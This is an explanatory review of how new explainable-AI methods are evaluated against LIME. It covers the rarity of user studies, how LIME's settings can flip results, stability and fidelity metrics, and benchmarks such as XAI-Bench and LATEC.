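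The other difference is the set of papers each review uses as its denominator. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduce an explanation method. Suh and colleagues included any paper whose title or abstract contains "XAI" or a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "transparent machine learning", except reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. Many of these papers probably use an existing explainer for another purpose, such as seeing which measurements drive a model of crop yields. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search doesn't separate types of research and that some research, such as work on scientific discovery, may not need a human evaluation.

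A made-up example shows how the two figures could both be correct. Suppose 30% of the 18,254 papers, or about 5,480, introduce a method. If 22% of those include a user study, as in Nauta and colleagues' sample, and no other papers do, there are about 1,200 user studies, or 6.6% of all the papers. The keyword search would have to find about one in nine of these to reach 128, which is plausible for a search that leaves out the term "user study".

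So 0.7% is best read as a minimum. At least 128 papers tested their explanations on people, and some of the other 99.3% may have done so too. Suh and colleagues partly anticipate this by saying that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would only be 7%. That is a reasonable defence of their broader point, since 7% is still low. But they also write that fewer than eight of every 1,000 papers that do not explicitly mention humans provide human validation. Their data can't support this, because they didn't read any papers without the human-related terms.

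They could have checked the figure by reading a random 200 of the 18,001 papers they had ruled out. This sample would contain hardly any user studies if the keywords had missed almost nothing, and about 13 if the true share were 7%.

The introduction to the paper by Suh and colleagues cites two much smaller reviews. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) looked at 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI, and Wells and Bednarz (2021) looked at 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The results of all these reviews vary widely:

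| Review | Papers | How the reviewers identified human evaluations | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, Howe and Sonenberg | 23 | A light scan of one workshop's papers | None |
| Dieber and Kirrane, corrected | 40 | Not stated | At least 10% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | Review of papers in one subfield | 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | Reading the main text of every paper | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Keywords, then reading 253 papers | At least 0.7% |

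One in five is the best of these estimates of how often people who propose an explanation method test it on users, because Nauta and colleagues read every paper in their sample and included only papers that had a method to test. Their figure is for prominent conferences up to 2020, so the rate could be different elsewhere or in later years.

### Many of the human studies are weak

Suh and colleagues closely read the 237 relevant papers with human-evaluation terms in the title or abstract and found that 109 had no human study. Some of these described their method as explainable by design and therefore in no need of testing. Others compared explanations with labels that people had produced earlier, or used human data to train the system. A count based on keywords alone would have overstated the number of human studies, because nearly half of its matches were false.

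The 128 real studies varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many participants they had, and another three gave only an approximate number. Many did not describe the participants' expertise or relationship to the researchers, so a reader can't tell whether the people praising an explainer were the developers' own colleagues. Many recruited college students for systems intended for doctors, pilots or security experts. Some studies that used experts had only two or three.

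Suh and colleagues also criticise many evaluations for, in effect, asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or asking participants to choose between the new explanation and one that was clearly worse, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Participants in such studies have little reason to say no and an obvious reason to prefer the new explanation. The paper does not report how many studies did this, so readers can't tell how many of the 128 provide useful evidence.

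Suh and colleagues regard human testing as the gold standard for any claim of explainability. This is right for claims about people, such as the LORE paper's claim that its method is more comprehensible than LIME, but less clearly right for a claim that a surrogate matches a black box. A paper that makes only this last kind of claim would count as a failure in their review, even if it tested the claim well.

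### Recent explainers still rely on fidelity

Nauta and colleagues' figures end in 2020. The 2025 papers on HF-LIME and Tilia, and the 2026 papers *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, all aimed for or measured fidelity to the black box, but these few examples can't show how common each kind of evaluation has been since 2020.

Four papers are far too few to give a rate, but they show that fidelity is still a standard way to argue for a new explainer. HF-LIME's comparison with LEMON is also a better test than DLIME's 2019 stability test, because HF-LIME could have scored worse than LEMON.

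## What a win over LIME does and does not show

A paper that reports a win over LIME has compared a new explainer with one version of LIME, run with one group of settings. The researchers usually also chose the metric and the neighbourhood, and either choice can decide the winner. Even if both choices are sound, the result may not hold for other versions or settings of LIME.

### Settings can reverse the sign of a coefficient

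Take the invented model in which a long time in the job raises the output by 0.10 if the applicant's income is high and lowers it by 0.15 if it is not. In the earlier calculation, LIME multiplied a sample's weight by 0.4 for each feature it lacked. If that multiplier is w, the coefficient for the long job is

(0.10 − 0.15w) / (1 + w)

which is positive when w is below two-thirds and negative when it is above. The kernel width determines w, and the width depends on the software. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the LIME package, sets it to 25 regardless of the number of columns. The package's own default would reach 25 only with about 1,100 columns.

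| Kernel width | w | Coefficient for the long job |
|---|---|---|
| Package default, in the LIME paper's formula | 0.41 | +0.03 |
| Package default, as Garreau and von Luxburg write it | 0.72 | −0.004 |
| DIANNA's 25 | 1.00 | −0.025 |

The first two rows are supposed to describe the same default. The value in the last row is also the feature's Shapley value, because with equal weights the regression averages the two effects.

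Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar reversal on real data. They trained a kernel regressor on measurements of wine, ran LIME 100 times at each of many kernel widths, and plotted the coefficients of four features. One coefficient changed sign as the width grew. All four shrank to zero at very small widths and stabilized at large ones. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise against narrow kernels and consider the default width satisfactory. Shrestha and colleagues, who developed HF-LIME, call the same default too wide to be local. An evaluator has to choose between these two positions when setting up LIME as a baseline.

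The bins matter too, even when the black box is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg show that with many samples, LIME's coefficient for a feature with slope λ is then

β = λ × (mean of the feature in the explained input's bin − average of its means in the other bins)

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the explained input has the value 1. With the default four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which has a mean of 2.5. The other three bins have means of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which average −0.83. The coefficient is λ times the difference, or 3.33λ. With five bins, the input falls in the middle bin, which has a mean of 0. The other four means also average 0, so the coefficient is zero however large λ is. In an experiment with ten such features, going from four bins to five reduced every coefficient to nearly zero.

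The LIME package also offers ten bins, which reduces the coefficient for this feature to 1.11λ. A feature with the value 9 gets 10λ with either four or ten bins. If the first feature has a slope of 4 and the second a slope of 1, LIME ranks the first higher with four bins (13.3 against 10) and the second higher with ten (4.4 against 10).

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyzed a simplified LIME and found that a poor choice of parameters could make important features of a linear model disappear from the explanation. They later showed that in the default version of LIME, the number of bins can do this but the kernel width alone cannot, because the width does not appear in the formula for a linear black box.

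Other software changes other parts of the procedure. The LIME function in the PiML toolbox fits the surrogate with the lasso, according to PiML's *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)* page. Garreau and von Luxburg mention that the programs localModel and iml treat the bins differently.

| Software | Difference from the LIME package's defaults for tables |
|---|---|
| LIME package, for images | Kernel width of 0.25, cosine distance, 1,000 samples instead of 5,000 |
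| DIANNA | Kernel width of 25 |
| PiML | Lasso instead of ridge regression |
| localModel | Bins chosen separately for each explained input |
| iml | No bins |

So a paper that says only that it "used LIME" has not told readers what the new explainer beat.

Unequal tuning can produce a win by itself. Suppose two explainers are equally good and each one's score varies at random with its settings. If a paper reports the best score from ten settings of its own explainer but runs LIME once with its defaults, its explainer will come out ahead 10 times out of 11. The LORE paper instead tuned LIME, trying it with between two and ten features and reporting its best result.

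Authors can reply that most people run LIME with its defaults, so the default score is what matters to users. This is a good argument for claiming that the new software works better out of the box, as long as the new explainer also uses one fixed set of defaults on every dataset. If the claim is that the method itself is better, both explainers need the same number of tuning attempts, on data that the final test does not use.

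### LIME varies between runs and between similar inputs

LIME's explanations vary because of random sampling, but according to *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), they can also change when the input, the model or the settings change. A paper that claims better stability should say which of these it tested.

The best-known test concerns the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how fast an explanation Φ can change near an input x:

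L̂(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

This measure estimates a local Lipschitz constant, and lower values mean a more stable explanation. It divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the two inputs, which Yeh and colleagues' sensitivity does not do.

They set ε to 0.1 and used an optimiser to search for the x′ that gave the largest ratio. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, the optimiser could call each of them only 40 times per input, compared with 200 times for five other explainers. A shorter search is less likely to find the worst case, so LIME and SHAP probably look slightly better than they should in comparison with the rest.

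On a simple two-dimensional dataset, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points. On handwritten digits, small changes that barely affected the network's prediction altered the explanations from every method, and LIME's most. Explainers that perturb the input were generally less stable than those that use gradients, but gradient-based explanations could also be unstable. For one photograph of a dog, the gradient-based heatmap changed markedly even though the predicted probability moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

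The measure combines several sources of change, including random sampling, because the two explanations come from separate runs and the paper does not mention a fixed seed. If a coefficient typically moves by 0.01 between runs and the two inputs are 0.01 apart, sampling noise alone adds about 1 to the ratio.

Another source is the bins. Suppose the bank's model is this simple formula:

probability of repayment = 0.80 + 0.02 × years in the job − 0.01 × debt as a percentage of income

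Suppose also that average debt in the four bins is 15%, 25%, 33% and 47%, and the boundary between the middle two is 29%. An applicant with 28% debt is in the second bin, so LIME's coefficient for debt is −0.01 × (25 − 31.7), or +0.07. An applicant with 30% debt is in the third bin, so the coefficient is −0.01 × (33 − 29), or −0.04. The sign changes even though the two applicants are almost identical and the model is linear.

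Inside a bin, the explanation doesn't change, apart from sampling noise. At the boundary, it changes by the same amount however close the two applicants are, so the ratio has no upper limit. LIME's score therefore depends heavily on whether the optimiser finds a boundary. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this could explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed. The sign change in the loan example makes sense, since the first applicant has less debt than the median and the second has more, but LIME's explanation changes too abruptly.

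The black box is a third source, and here LIME's defenders have a good reply. If the model's behaviour changes sharply near an input, a faithful explanation has to change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that whether this is desirable depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone using the model to learn about its subject needs an explanation that focuses on stable patterns.

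*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) relates the stability of SHAP explanations to the stability of the black box. If the model's output changes by at most L times the Euclidean distance between two nearby inputs, the Shapley values change by at most 2√d · L times that distance, where d is the number of features. For the bank's four features, the bound is 4L times the distance. If the model meets this condition only with some probability, the bound on the Shapley values also holds only with some probability. The proof is for exact Shapley values, so it does not cover the sampling noise in Kernel SHAP.

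Stability also depends on a setting. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies C-LIME, a version of LIME without bins, and proves that its Lipschitz constant is at most

(largest gradient of the black box) / 2σ

where σ is the spread of the perturbations. Doubling σ halves this limit. A new explainer might therefore beat LIME on stability only because it averages over a wider region, which LIME could do as well.

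An explainer can be less stable than others and still be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third explainer, LPI, on logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose workings are known. On average, LIME was the least stable of the three, but its explanations were the most accurate by two measures of similarity. SHAP was the most stable by the Lipschitz measure, and LPI was the most stable by two other measures. Any of the three could therefore win a comparison that used only one of these metrics.

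### How many repetitions a fair comparison needs

There is no standard number of repetitions, and the right number depends on the claim. Garreau and von Luxburg usually run LIME 100 times on each input they explain. They also recommend using as many samples as possible, since their earlier analysis shows that sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of samples. Their mathematical guarantee is not a practical guide to choosing that number, because it would require over a hundred trillion samples for four columns and four bins. In their experiments with 10 and 20 features, however, the average of 100 runs with 5,000 samples each closely matched the theory.

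If a paper compares a new explainer with LIME on a single input, ordinary statistics can roughly estimate how many runs of LIME are needed. Suppose the new explainer is deterministic and LIME's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of s. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of s requires about 8 runs of LIME. Detecting a difference of s/2 requires about 31 runs, and s/4 about 125.

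Most papers report an average over many inputs, and explaining more inputs improves the precision of that average more than repeating runs on the same inputs. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of s between inputs and also between runs on the same input. Explaining 100 inputs once each gives the average a standard error of 0.14s, while explaining ten inputs ten times each takes the same number of runs but gives a standard error of 0.33s. With several hundred inputs, one run of LIME on each may therefore be enough to compare average fidelity.

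A claim about stability requires repeated runs on every input. The estimated run-to-run standard deviation has a standard error of about 24% with ten runs, the number Zafar and Khan used for DLIME, and about 7% with 100 runs.

Researchers should also count each method's queries to the black box. Averaging ten LIME runs gives a steadier explanation but takes ten times as many queries. If a new explainer makes 50,000 queries, researchers should compare it with LIME allowed the same number.

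### Forty-eight variants, and half of them without code

LIME dates from 2016, and many researchers have tried to improve it since. In their 2025 survey, Knab and colleagues list 48 techniques that modify it and sort them by the fault they address. Of the 48, 21 address more than one fault, so these counts add up to more than 48:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The surrogate does not match the black box | 23 |
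| Stability | Explanations change between runs or with small changes | 20 |
| Interpretability | Users cannot easily read the explanation | 13 |
| Locality | The samples do not represent the area around the input | 11 |
| Efficiency | Explanations take too long to compute | 3 |

About 20 other explainers aim to be more stable than standard LIME, so a new one that beats LIME on stability could still be the best or the worst of them. The HF-LIME paper reduces this problem by including LEMON as a second baseline.

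Knab and colleagues found that about half of the techniques have no public code. They believe this is why many papers that address a known fault in LIME compare their solution only with standard LIME. Papers that include another variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because both have public code. S-LIME (a different method from s-LIME) estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs, and BayLIME uses a Bayesian regression that can incorporate prior knowledge. Both mainly aim to make LIME more stable, so they are natural baselines for another method with that aim, but much less so for a variant meant to make explanations easier to read.

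They also criticise authors for choosing metrics that confirm the contribution they claim, and for running user surveys with different tasks and sample sizes. Their categories show that a variant may not be tested on the problem it is meant to fix. For example, they list LIME-SUP as a remedy for instability, but its developers mainly measured R², a fidelity metric.

These criticisms are plausible but hard to check. The survey deliberately names no offending papers, and it does not count how many compare only with standard LIME. The 48 techniques also include the surveyors' own variant, DSEG-LIME. About 24 of the techniques do have code, so missing code is a good excuse for leaving out a particular rival but not all of them. Researchers can also write their own version of a rival, as Hu and colleagues did with K-LIME, although readers then have to trust that they did it well.

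### Both explainers may be poor

A comparison with LIME is relative, so the winner can still be bad. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that in their simplified version of LIME, the surrogate's error near the explained input generally stays above zero, even for a linear black box. The main reason is that sorting values into bins discards information. The surrogate's input records only whether a value is in the same bin as the explained input, so the surrogate predicts the same output for every value outside that bin.

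For a linear black box with evenly spread features and equally weighted samples, LIME's surrogate has an R² of about 57% when the explained input's values are all in the outer bins, but only about 6% when they are all in the middle bins. An ordinary linear regression without bins would reach 100% in both cases, so an explainer could beat LIME by a wide margin just by leaving out the bins. Binning may also be part of the reason for the low R² values that some of Dieber and Kirrane's interviewees noticed.

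A percentage improvement over LIME can hide an error that is still too large for users. Suppose LIME's predictions differ from those of the bank's model by 0.30 on average, and a new explainer's differ by 0.15. The error is 50% lower, but 0.15 is still too large for an applicant whose probability of repayment is 0.45 and who wants to know what would lift it above 0.5. The paper should report the actual error and compare it with the precision users need.

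It should also include an explainer that is obviously useless. The right one depends on the metric:

- For fidelity near the input, a constant equal to the black box's prediction.
- For stability, the same list of features for every input.
- For usefulness to people, random features, as in the second study with the fraud analysts.

The original LIME paper included a random baseline in its simulated experiments, but many later comparisons leave such baselines out. Beating LIME shows that a method is better than a trivial explainer only if LIME itself beats the trivial explainer on the same metric. LIME's standing as a serious method doesn't guarantee this, and in a narrow neighbourhood it may lose even to a constant explainer.

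### A slope and a Shapley value answer different questions

Two explainers can also disagree because they measure different things. In the earlier example, where the formula uses years in the job and debt, the model outputs 0.74 for an applicant with 12 years in the job and 30% debt. The average applicant has 5 years in the job and 30% debt, and the average output is 0.60.

One way to explain the prediction is by the slopes. An extra year in the job adds 0.02, and an extra percentage point of debt subtracts 0.01. Because the features have different units, it is fairer to compare the effects of typical changes, such as one standard deviation. If that is 4 years for time in the job and 12 percentage points for debt, the typical change in time in the job adds 0.08 and the typical change in debt subtracts 0.12, so debt is the more important feature.

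Shapley values give a different ranking. If the two features are independent, learning the applicant's time in the job raises the expected output by 0.14, whether or not debt is already known, so time in the job gets 0.14. Debt gets zero because the applicant's debt is average. Garreau and von Luxburg note that, for a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its slope times its distance from the average.

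Default LIME gives neither of these answers. If average time in the job is 1, 3, 5 and 11 years in the four bins, LIME's coefficient for that feature is 0.02 × (11 − 3), or +0.16.

| Explanation | Job | Debt | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | +0.02 per year | −0.01 per point | What would a small change do? |
| Shapley value | +0.14 | 0 | Why does this applicant differ from the average? |
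| Default LIME | +0.16 | −0.04 | How does this applicant's bin compare with the others? |

All three are correct, and the black box is simple enough that none is an approximation. But an applicant who wants a higher score should look at the slopes, because reducing debt by 10 points would add 0.10, while debt's Shapley value of zero might suggest that debt doesn't matter. A loan officer who wants to know why this applicant scored 0.14 above average should look at the Shapley values. SHAP loses if an evaluator measures distance from the true slopes, but an explainer that reports the slopes perfectly loses if the evaluator measures distance from the Shapley values.

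In *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023) define LIME and SHAP side by side and argue for matching explanation methods to what users need. Evaluators can likewise start from a user's question, such as what the model would predict if the applicant paid off some debt, and score each explainer on how well it answers that question. SHAP might then lose to an explainer that reports a slope, but the loss would show that SHAP is the wrong tool for that question, not that its Shapley values are inaccurate.

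### Why LIME is still a useful comparator

None of this is a reason to drop LIME from comparisons. Knab and colleagues report that 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025, so most readers already know what it does. The software is free and still maintained. Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty (2025) released a new version of the R package *lime* in December 2025. LIME also works with any model that returns numbers, including models that gradient-based explainers can't handle.

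Researchers also understand LIME's faults unusually well. Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas predict what default LIME should return for several simple kinds of model. Authors can use them to check that they have run LIME correctly before reporting that they beat it. Few newer variants have had this kind of analysis, so a surprising result against one of them is harder to interpret.

A shared comparator could also link papers that never tested each other's methods. If one explainer has 30% less error than LIME and another has 50% less, the second is probably better, provided that LIME performed equally well in both tests. The two papers that tested MAPLE against LIME allow a rough check of this, because they used the same metric, the same width and some of the same datasets. LIME's mean squared error was nearly the same in both papers on Housing, Music and Communities (between 0.11 and 0.14).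 On Autompgs and Winequality-red, it fell from about 0.08 and 0.09 in the first paper to 0.04 and 0.03 in the second. The black box had changed from a support vector model to a neural network. Indirect comparisons through LIME therefore need the same black box as well as the same data, metric and settings, and few pairs of papers share all of these.

LIME works best as one of several baselines. It lets readers compare a new result with older ones and check whether the experiment works as expected, while a comparison with a newer LIME variant shows whether the new explainer improves on existing methods.

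### When a win over LIME is informative

A win over LIME is good evidence for a new explainer if the comparison meets these conditions:

- The authors name the software and its version, list the settings, and tune both explainers equally or neither.
- The new explainer wins over a range of neighbourhoods and settings that users might reasonably choose.
- The test covers many inputs and several random seeds, and both explainers can make the same number of queries.
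- At least one rival is a recent variant that addresses the same fault.
- A trivial explainer does clearly worse than the winner, and the winner's error is small enough for the intended use.
- Both explainers are trying to answer the question that the metric scores.
- The new explainer could have lost, because the metric is not simply the quantity that it minimises or the fault that it removes by design.

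A narrower claim needs fewer of these checks. If the bank only wants to know whether to replace its current LIME package and settings, it doesn't need to tune LIME or test the other 48 variants. It can compare the new explainer with its existing LIME on a few hundred of its own applications. But a paper that recommends an explainer to everyone has to show that the explainer's advantage doesn't depend on one bank's data or one version of LIME.

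## Tests with many explainers, shared metrics or known answers

Developers who choose the metric, competing methods and settings for a comparison can unintentionally determine its result. Researchers have tried to limit this by building data or models for which the correct explanation can be computed, running many explainers on a fixed set of metrics, and documenting each metric in a standard form.

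### Data with a known distribution

Many metrics remove a feature and measure how the model's output changes. For example, an evaluator might remove an applicant's debt by replacing it with the average debt of people who match the applicant in everything else. Evaluators can't calculate that average exactly for real applicants, because hardly any of them match each other that closely.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, avoided the problem by generating the data themselves. Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, draws features from a known distribution with a chosen correlation ρ and computes labels from a known formula. The evaluator can then calculate the averages exactly, and with them the model's true Shapley values. The benchmark has five metrics:

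- Faithfulness is the correlation between the features' weights and the changes in output when each feature is removed alone.
- GT-Shapley is the correlation between the weights and the true Shapley values.
- ROAR, short for remove and retrain, deletes the features with the highest weights, retrains the model and measures how much worse it gets.
- Monotonicity adds features in order of weight and counts how often one changes the output more than the next.
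- Infidelity is the metric from Yeh and colleagues.

These results are averages over ten trials for a neural network with ρ = 0.5. SHAPR is a version of SHAP for correlated features.

| Metric | Random weights | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.002 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.651 | 0.799 |
| GT-Shapley | 0.004 | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.810 | 0.930 |
| ROAR | 0.380 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.455 | 0.465 |
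| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.036 |

LIME scores worse than SHAP on every metric, though only the gaps on faithfulness and GT-Shapley are clearly larger than the variation between trials. MAPLE does better than LIME on infidelity but worse on faithfulness and GT-Shapley. On this data, every explainer's monotonicity score is close to the random baseline's.

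The metrics disagreed more on a simulated version of a wine dataset, with a decision tree as the black box. MAPLE came first on ROAR, but its faithfulness was 0.034, close to that of random weights. SHAPR's correlation with the true Shapley values was 0.945, but random weights scored better on ROAR (0.698 against 0.549). A developer could have presented either explainer as the best by reporting only one metric.

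Liu and colleagues also found that explainers generally became less faithful as features became more correlated. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% at a correlation of ρ = 0.99. The metric may account for some of that fall. If high debt and missed payments nearly always occur together, an applicant with both has roughly the debt that the missed payments predict. Replacing the debt with its predicted value then changes almost nothing, so the metric compares features by small leftover differences. LIME instead compares the applicant with a sample in which debt and missed payments are independent.

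The same kind of averaging can give Shapley credit to a feature that the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. For explaining why a model denied a loan, they recommend a different version, which treats the removed features as independent of the rest. XAI-Bench supports both versions. Sarpong and Commey also recommend the independent version as the default for tree-based models, and they recommend discussing the other version when the correlation is structural and meaningful.

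### Models that contain their own explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in 2016 on models whose relevant words they knew. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, went further and checked the size of each contribution. They used additive models, whose output is a sum of separate terms:

F(x) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ

Each term depends on one feature or a few together, and its value is the correct contribution. When a term contains two features, an explainer usually gives each its own weight. The MatchEffects algorithm finds the smallest groups that can be compared, so the sum of the two weights is checked against the joint term.

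The main error measure was cosine distance, which is 0 when the explainer's contributions are proportional to the true ones and 1 when the two are unrelated. The table includes three of the five explainers. A generalised additive model (GAM) is a sum of smooth curves, and the neural networks were also built as sums.

| Data and model | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 |
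| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit data, GAM | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit data, neural network | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 |

SHAP is far ahead, and LIME beats MAPLE in six of the seven rows. But the scoring method favours SHAP. Suppose a model adds points for time in the job, rising for ten years and then staying at 0.20, and subtracts 0.10 for each missed payment. For an applicant with 12 years in the job and two missed payments, the true contributions are +0.20 and −0.20. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply LIME's and MAPLE's coefficients by the feature values. The best local line has a slope of zero for time in the job, so its contributions would be 0 and −0.20, a cosine distance of 0.29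 from the true ones. SHAP's values are each contribution minus its average, and they add the true average back, which gives exactly +0.20 and −0.20.

This also works for joint terms, because the Shapley values of the features in a separate group add up to the group's contribution minus its average. So exact Shapley values should have almost no error on any additive model, and SHAP's score mainly measures how well the software estimates them. LIME's zero is still correct for an applicant who asks whether another year in the job would help.

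The researchers also tested 2,000 randomly generated formulas. Every explainer's error grew with the number of features and interactions. Whether LIME or MAPLE did better depended on if the distance measured only the proportions of the contributions or also their size. LIME failed to explain many of the formulas, and those it did explain tended to be simpler, so its average looks better than it should.

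One of Carmichael and Scheirer's results bears directly on local fidelity. On the real datasets, they measured how well each explainer's contributions added up to the model's prediction and how close they were to the true contributions. The rank correlation between the two measures was 1.00 for the COMPAS neural network but 0.20 for the FICO GAM. These figures are imprecise because each comparison included at most five explainers, but they support the objection that an explainer can match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model produced them.

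### The correct answer depends on the question

SHAPR beat SHAP on GT-Shapley in XAI-Bench but lost to it on additive models. Both tests have a known answer, but its definition differs between them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a third definition in their synthetic tests of nine explainers. In the tests on tabular data, each feature has 100 steps, and its correct importance is the change in the model's output when the feature drops by one step.

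| Test | Correct weight for a feature | Explanation that should score best |
|---|---|---|
| XAI-Bench, GT-Shapley | Its Shapley value, allowing for correlation | Shapley values that allow for correlation |
| Additive models | The value of its term | Ordinary Shapley values, with averages added back |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, tables | The effect of lowering it by one step | The model's slopes |

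The labels in the tabular test depend on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

When x₁ is 1, it contributes 0.5, more than the other two features could contribute together. But lowering it to 0.99 changes the sum by only about 0.00006, while lowering x₂ from 0.50 to 0.49 changes the sum by about 0.0028. By the one-step definition, x₂ is about 45 times as important. The explained model is a neural network trained on the labels, so its numbers will differ, but an explainer that credits x₁ for its large contribution can score worse for the same reason.

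For images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted an earlier benchmark of artificial birds. They remove a part, such as the wings, and measure the change in the prediction. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are familiar to the model. This avoids a problem with most removal tests, in which the output may change only because the input looks strange. They conclude that current explainers have significant limitations. However, LIME used 1,500 samples on the bird images and Kernel SHAP only 25, so a comparison between the two would partly reflect these settings.

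Known answers can also be wrong about the model. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) point out in *OpenXAI* that a model may use features that are only correlated with the ones in the labelling formula. A benchmark based on the formula's features would then penalise a correct explanation. They criticise XAI-Bench for this, but its metrics query the trained model, so XAI-Bench seems less prone to the problem than tests that take the labelling formula as the answer.

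Their own data generator, SynthGauss, produces well-separated clusters of data, keeps the features independent within each cluster, and sets which features matter there. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data must use the intended features. The guarantee doesn't cover data like a bank's, where income, debt and missed payments are correlated and applicants don't fall into well-separated clusters.

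Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that fails on simple additive models should not be trusted on complicated ones. This is reasonable if the explainer made a real error rather than using a different definition of contribution. Success on simple models is harder to generalise, because an explainer can do well on three independent features and badly on 100 correlated ones. Liu and colleagues accept that their synthetic data almost certainly differs from real data.

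### LATEC: 17 explainers and 20 metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) uses many metrics because real models have no known answers. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explainers for computer vision, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. It has 11 metrics for faithfulness, six for robustness (close to what other researchers call stability) and three for complexity. The data are ordinary images, 3D medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as points in space. Each type has three datasets and three model architectures. Not every explainer works with every model, which leaves 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs.

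The researchers picked standard metrics from widely used software and fixed their settings before ranking the explainers, which prevents a developer from choosing a metric after seeing which explainer wins. But they first adjusted the settings of any metric that hardly distinguished the explainers, so some differences may look larger than they would with the usual settings.

For each metric, they combined the scores across datasets and models and ranked the explainers. LIME's position depended heavily on the type of data:

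| Data | Explainers ranked | LIME's faithfulness ranks | Mean faithfulness rank | Mean robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 17 | 9th to 17th | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| 3D scans | 17 | 3rd to 17th | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Point clouds | 14 | 1st to 8th | 5.2 | 13.2 |

LIME had the worst mean rank for faithfulness on images and, by a narrow margin, the best on point clouds. A method that beat LIME only on images would therefore have beaten one of the weakest explainers available for that kind of data.

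The result for 3D scans should be treated with caution because three faithfulness metrics rank all 17 explainers in the same order, and long stretches of that order match the order in the paper's table. This looks more like tied or missing scores than a real ranking. LIME's 3rd places all come from these metrics, and without them its mean rank is 11.0.

LIME's settings are another reason for caution. Klein and colleagues gave it ten samples per explanation, while the LIME package defaults to 1,000 for images. They divided each image into about 200 features, each a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and treated each of the 1,024 points in a cloud as a feature. Ten samples cannot determine that many coefficients. This probably accounts for much of LIME's poor robustness, though it doesn't explain why LIME did best on point clouds, where it had the most coefficients to estimate. They checked how sensitive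 the rankings were to explainer settings, but only for the five best-ranked explainers.

### Metrics for one property can disagree almost at random

Metrics that measure faithfulness well should rank an explainer similarly. Klein and colleagues tested whether an explainer's ranks across eleven faithfulness metrics varied less than random ranks would. For four explainers on images, including DeepLIFT and occlusion, the ranks varied significantly less than random in only about 27% of cases. The metrics agreed much more on other explainers, including Kernel SHAP.

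Occlusion, which here covers part of the image, ranked anywhere from 2nd to 16th for faithfulness on images, depending on the metric. Those ranks have a standard deviation of about 5.1, compared with about 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17. Klein and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the region perturbation metric, which, like occlusion, replaces whole regions of the image. Occlusion came 3rd on that metric but 16th on pixel flipping, which changes the image in much finer steps. DLIME and LIME-SUP had the same advantage on metrics that measured what they were designed to improve.

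Some metrics disagree by design. Deletion metrics remove pixels, which can produce images unlike anything in the training data. The ROAD metric was meant to correct this by filling the gaps with plausible values, and its scores are negatively correlated with those of the deletion metrics.

Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that they are right. The three complexity metrics gave nearly the same rankings, but all of them treat each pixel separately, so they score a few scattered pixels better than one compact region, though most people would probably find the region easier to understand. Klein and colleagues doubt these rankings and recommend new metrics or user studies.

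### What an average rank leaves out

On point clouds, LIME had the best mean rank of 14 explainers for faithfulness and the worst for robustness. Averaging the two gives 9.2, which suggests a mediocre explainer and doesn't help readers decide whether to use it. An engineer looking for faults in a model might accept explanations that vary between runs, but a bank can't give the same applicant different reasons on different days.

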